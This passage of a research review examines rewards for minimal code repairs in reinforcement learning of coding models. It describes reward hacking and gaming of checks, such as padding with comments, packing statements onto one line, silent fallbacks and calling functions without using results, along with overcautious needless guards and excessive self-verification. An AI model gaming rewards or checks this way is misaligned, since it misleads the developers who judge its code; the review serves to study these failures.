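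In reinforcement learning, the model instead wrote 16 repairs of each program, and training favoured the better ones. The researchers cite earlier findings that imitation overfits to narrow artificial data. The second method also used imitation but did fine on new bugs, and its examples came from the model itself. Learning from the model's own attempts therefore seems to explain the accuracy, while scoring fresh attempts throughout training probably explains the smaller edits and the intact general ability.

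The smaller edits also carried over to real bugs in Java programs. The 4B model's average repair shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 changed tokens, although it solved only about 7% of these bugs both before and after training.

The reward was $0.1 - E$ for a working repair and −0.2 for a failed one, so a working repair with an excess $E$ above 0.3 scored less than a failure. The repair with six lines of checks would get −0.27, and the model would score higher by submitting a small patch that doesn't work. This did no visible harm in the experiment, where every bug had a short fix and the model passed more often than one trained on correctness alone (78.2% against 73.5%). It could do a lot of harm on tasks where a good solution may need extra code.

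### Penalizing size only among successful repairs

The method that Ke and colleagues propose, EA-GRPO, always scores a working repair above a failed one. A failure earns zero, and a success earns

$$R_i = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i - \mu}{s}\right).$$

Here $D_i$ is the size of the edit, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of edit size among the group's successful attempts, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The value of $\beta$ is 0.05, so a successful attempt always earns at least 0.95. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the group succeeds.

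GRPO's normalization can magnify even a small deduction of at most 0.05. If all the attempts pass, their rewards differ only because of edit size, and dividing by the standard deviation gives that difference full weight whatever the value of $\beta$. If one attempt in eight fails, the largest and smallest successful edits differ by only about 0.1 in advantage. The penalty therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker on tasks the model has mastered, where a pass/fail reward gives no signal.

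With this reward, the 7B model's repairs were both correct and minimal 81.6% of the time in Python, compared with 47.4% after training with a test-only reward. In Verilog, the figures were 68.1% and 8.5%. Accuracy was also slightly higher in both languages. In the rounding function that the test-only model had rewritten, the new model changed the two faulty lines and kept the guard for empty text.

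Increasing the penalty by raising $\beta$ to 0.25 lowered the Python pass rate from 91.2% to 88.8% and produced fewer minimal repairs. When Zhan and colleagues ran EA-GRPO on newer models, the pass rate was 1.8 points lower than with test-only training at 4B and 4.6 points lower at 9B, but 1.0 point higher at 27B.

They attribute this result to the weak correlation between edit size and passing. That explains why smaller edits don't help much, but not why they would hurt. The starting models' smaller edits passed slightly more often. Perhaps the model learned to make small edits on easy tasks and then made them on hard ones too, where rewriting the function had given it the best chance of passing.

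### Rewarding the lines that made the repair work

Zhan and colleagues' own method, PreciseCoder, checks whether each edit did something useful. It compares the model's repair with a reference fix, one fault at a time:

1. Start with the program as the reference fix leaves it.
2. Take out the reference fix for one fault and put the model's edit there instead.
3. Run the tests. If they pass, the model has repaired that fault.
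4. Find the smallest part of the model's edit that still repairs it. Those lines were needed.

Recall $R$ is the share of faults repaired, and precision $P$ is the share of all edited lines that were needed. A repair may use slightly more lines than the reference without losing precision. The two combine into an $F_1$ score, which is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{reward} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,T + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1.$$

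$T$ is 1 if the whole program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. If it passes, recall counts as 1.

Suppose a function averages a list of prices but divides by `len(prices) + 1`. Deleting the `+ 1` fixes it.

| Attempt | Tests | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the line | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrects the line and adds three lines of checks | Pass | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
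| Changes twelve lines, one of them needed | Pass | 1/12 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Adds the checks but leaves the bug | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A failed attempt can still earn a reward. If a program has two faults and the model repairs only one, without any unnecessary lines, it gets 0.22. The figures are only a guide to the training signal, because PreciseCoder normalizes the test result and the $F_1$ score separately before adding them. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with six attempts per group, every success still outranks every failure if the weight on $F_1$ is below 0.37.

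They compared several rewards on the 4B model:

| Reward | Pass rate | Edit precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Tests with a size penalty (EA-GRPO) | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 |
| Tests and precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Tests and recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests and $F_1$ (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

PreciseCoder cut the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.0 at the same pass rate. Adding precision alone gave the smallest edits but fewer working repairs.

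The most surprising result is that adding recall cut the average edit to 3.8 lines and gave the highest pass rate, even though recall doesn't penalize wasted lines. A likely reason is that a rewritten function is hard to match to the reference fix fault by fault, so it can pass the tests and still score badly on recall. If so, much of the improvement comes from rewarding the model for repairing the code where the bug is, and penalizing waste accounts for only the last line or so of the reduction.

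The equal pass rate may make the $F_1$ reward look slightly better than it is. When the researchers raised the weight on $F_1$ from zero to one sixth, the 4B model's pass rate fell by 2.9 points. The 9B model lost 1.4 points compared with test-only training, and the 27B model gained 3.0 in a single run. Raising the weight from one sixth to five sixths made almost no difference, partly because normalization cancels the weight whenever all the attempts in a group pass. A trainer therefore can't use the weight to set the penalty for a needless line.

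The effect carried over to larger tasks, though it was weaker in the biggest model. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model's successful patches were 29% larger than the human fixes after training with PreciseCoder, compared with 58% after training with tests alone. It also solved more of the tasks with PreciseCoder (32.7% against 28.1%). For the 27B model, successful patches were 42% and 47% larger than the human fixes, respectively.

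### Useful guards and one-line fallbacks

All of these rewards treat a guard that no test triggers as waste. If a model adds a one-line guard to a one-line fix, precision falls to one half and the reward for passing falls from 1 to 0.89. Before normalization, the guard therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of passing by more than an eighth, for example from 80% to just over 90%. A guard against a fault that happens one time in twenty could easily be worth a minute of a reviewer's time, but this reward would discourage it. None of the three studies counted useful guards that the trained models left out. Guards already in the program are less likely to be lost, because deleting one also counts as an edit.

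An edit penalty can also favour silent fallbacks. If a program crashes because an item has no price, changing `prices[item_id]` to `prices.get(item_id, 0)` alters one line and a few tokens. If the tests accept the result, PreciseCoder gives it the full reward. A proper fix that reports the missing price might take three lines and would score lower under the size-based rewards. The proper fix would score higher only if a better test, such as one that requires an error, rejected the fallback.

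Models could exploit the measurements too. Counting lines rewards a model for putting several statements on one line, and the token distance ignores comments, so a model can add any number of them without raising it. The studies don't report either exploit, but they didn't check for them.

PreciseCoder and the reward in *When Models Edit Too Much* also need a reference fix. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a developer's patch or a model's own working fix could serve as the reference. But two good implementations of a new feature may share almost no lines, so distance from one of them is a poor measure of needless code. EA-GRPO needs only the original program and its tests, but when the agent writes a new file, every line counts as an edit, so the penalty depends only on length.

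### Scoring code with automatic checkers

A static analyser inspects code without running it and lists suspected faults, such as unused variables or `except` clauses that catch too much. It needs no reference fix, so a trainer can use it on any code.

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several analysers into a single score. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is

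$$\frac{1}{1+W}.$$

This score made up half the reward. The share of tests passed made up 30%, and correct formatting the rest.

The researchers trained three small models with and without the quality score. Human judges who didn't know which model had written each program preferred the quality-trained Qwen model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Qwen also passed more tests with the score than without it, 69% against 57%, and Llama passed about as many either way. The paper concludes that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but this isn't true of the smallest model, OLMo 2, which passed 30.5% of tests without the score and only 21.7% with it.

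The formula may be part of the reason. A single medium-severity finding cuts the quality score from 1 to 0.29, which lowers the reward by 0.36. Passing every test adds only 0.30, so a program that fails every test but has no findings can score higher than a correct program with one medium-severity finding. A tenth finding of the same kind lowers the reward by about 0.002. The paper also describes the quality reward as an average of the analyser's scores, and if that means an average over categories, the first finding lowers the reward by less than 0.36. A weak model that rarely passes tests can raise such a reward more easily by writing tidy code.

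One pair of programs in the paper shows how caution can change form under this reward. The task was to add up the numbers at certain positions in a list. The model trained without the quality score put the addition in a `try` block that skipped missing positions, though none could be missing. The model trained with the score dropped the `try` block but began with `if not data: return 0`. The check is needless for an empty list, which would have given 0 anyway. If a caller passes `None` by mistake, the check acts as a silent fallback and returns 0, while the first program raises an error.

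The analysers also deduct points for missing descriptions and type annotations, which rewards a model for adding them whether or not a reader needs them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 ways to cheat a coding reward, including flooding code with comments, gaming type annotations and gaming complexity scores. A model wrote the paper's example runs, so they don't show how common these tricks are. The best detector tested, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several runs and 45% when it saw one at a time, so a model used to catch this kind of cheating would probably miss a good deal of it.

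### Graders with written criteria

A language model can judge things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a change goes beyond the request. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), one agent explores a project and writes a checklist for the task. A grader then scores patches against the checklist without running them. Such an agent could find out which inputs ever reach a function, and therefore which guards the function needs. But if the agent is overcautious, it may add guards to the checklist that the program doesn't need.

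The most direct account of using such graders in training comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) write that models trained only on tests have no incentive to write good code, and that the results include wordiness and too many `try` blocks. They trained their own model with tests, written criteria for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a web browser. They also had people look for ways to fool the graders, and report that several rounds of this greatly reduced the number of bad solutions that passed. They don't report how much the written criteria improved the code, and they describe the training as relatively small in scale.

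Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the next model in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. They trained it with about a hundred times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as SWE-1.5. They say the preview version avoids the unnecessary unit tests and documentation that SWE-1.5 wrote, but that large-scale training brought "excessive self-verification" and a high number of turns. This pattern fits graders that read only the final code, because unneeded documentation appears in the finished patch and repeated checks don't. However, Baronio and colleagues don't say which graders they used for SWE-1.6, and they give no counts of either behaviour.

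Cosine, another developer, says it made reducing low-quality AI code a main goal of reinforcement learning for its Lumen Outpost model. Companies that sell coding models benefit from such claims, so these accounts are better evidence that developers see the problem than that they have solved it.

Good criteria also take a long time to write. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a benchmark of whether patches are fit to merge, open-source maintainers set standards for their own projects, including whether a patch stays within its scope. They spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 1,000 training tasks would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Cognition's researchers also reviewed every task by hand, because grading against written criteria is subjective.

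Delay is easier to penalize than needless code because a clock can measure it. Applied Compute, which worked with Cognition on a model that finds bugs while a programmer is editing, describes reinforcement learning as a way to choose the balance between quality, cost and speed. A time penalty would discourage needless reruns that a grader of finished code can't detect, but it would also discourage useful ones.

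### Making an agent build on its own code

A trainer could also give the agent a series of tasks in the same project, so that it has to extend the code it wrote earlier. Bad code would then make the later tasks harder and lower the reward, without anyone having to define bad code. However, the later tasks may not become much harder.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested agents on 75 such series of five tasks each. They counted a function as duplicated if the agent repeated most of its logic in new code instead of calling it. The share of series containing a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% by the fifth, while pass rates barely changed, so a reward based on the later tests would hardly have discouraged duplication. Such a reward might discourage it over longer series, but training would then have to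 link a failure in, say, the twentieth task to a choice made in the second.

The agents usually duplicated their own functions despite having read them. Every combination of model and agent program read at least 98.9% of the earlier functions it should have reused, but called only 67% to 86% of them. A direct reward for reuse might change this behavior. But Ma and colleagues' measure counts a function as reused whenever the new code calls it, so an agent could earn the reward by calling the function and ignoring the result, which would add another needless line.
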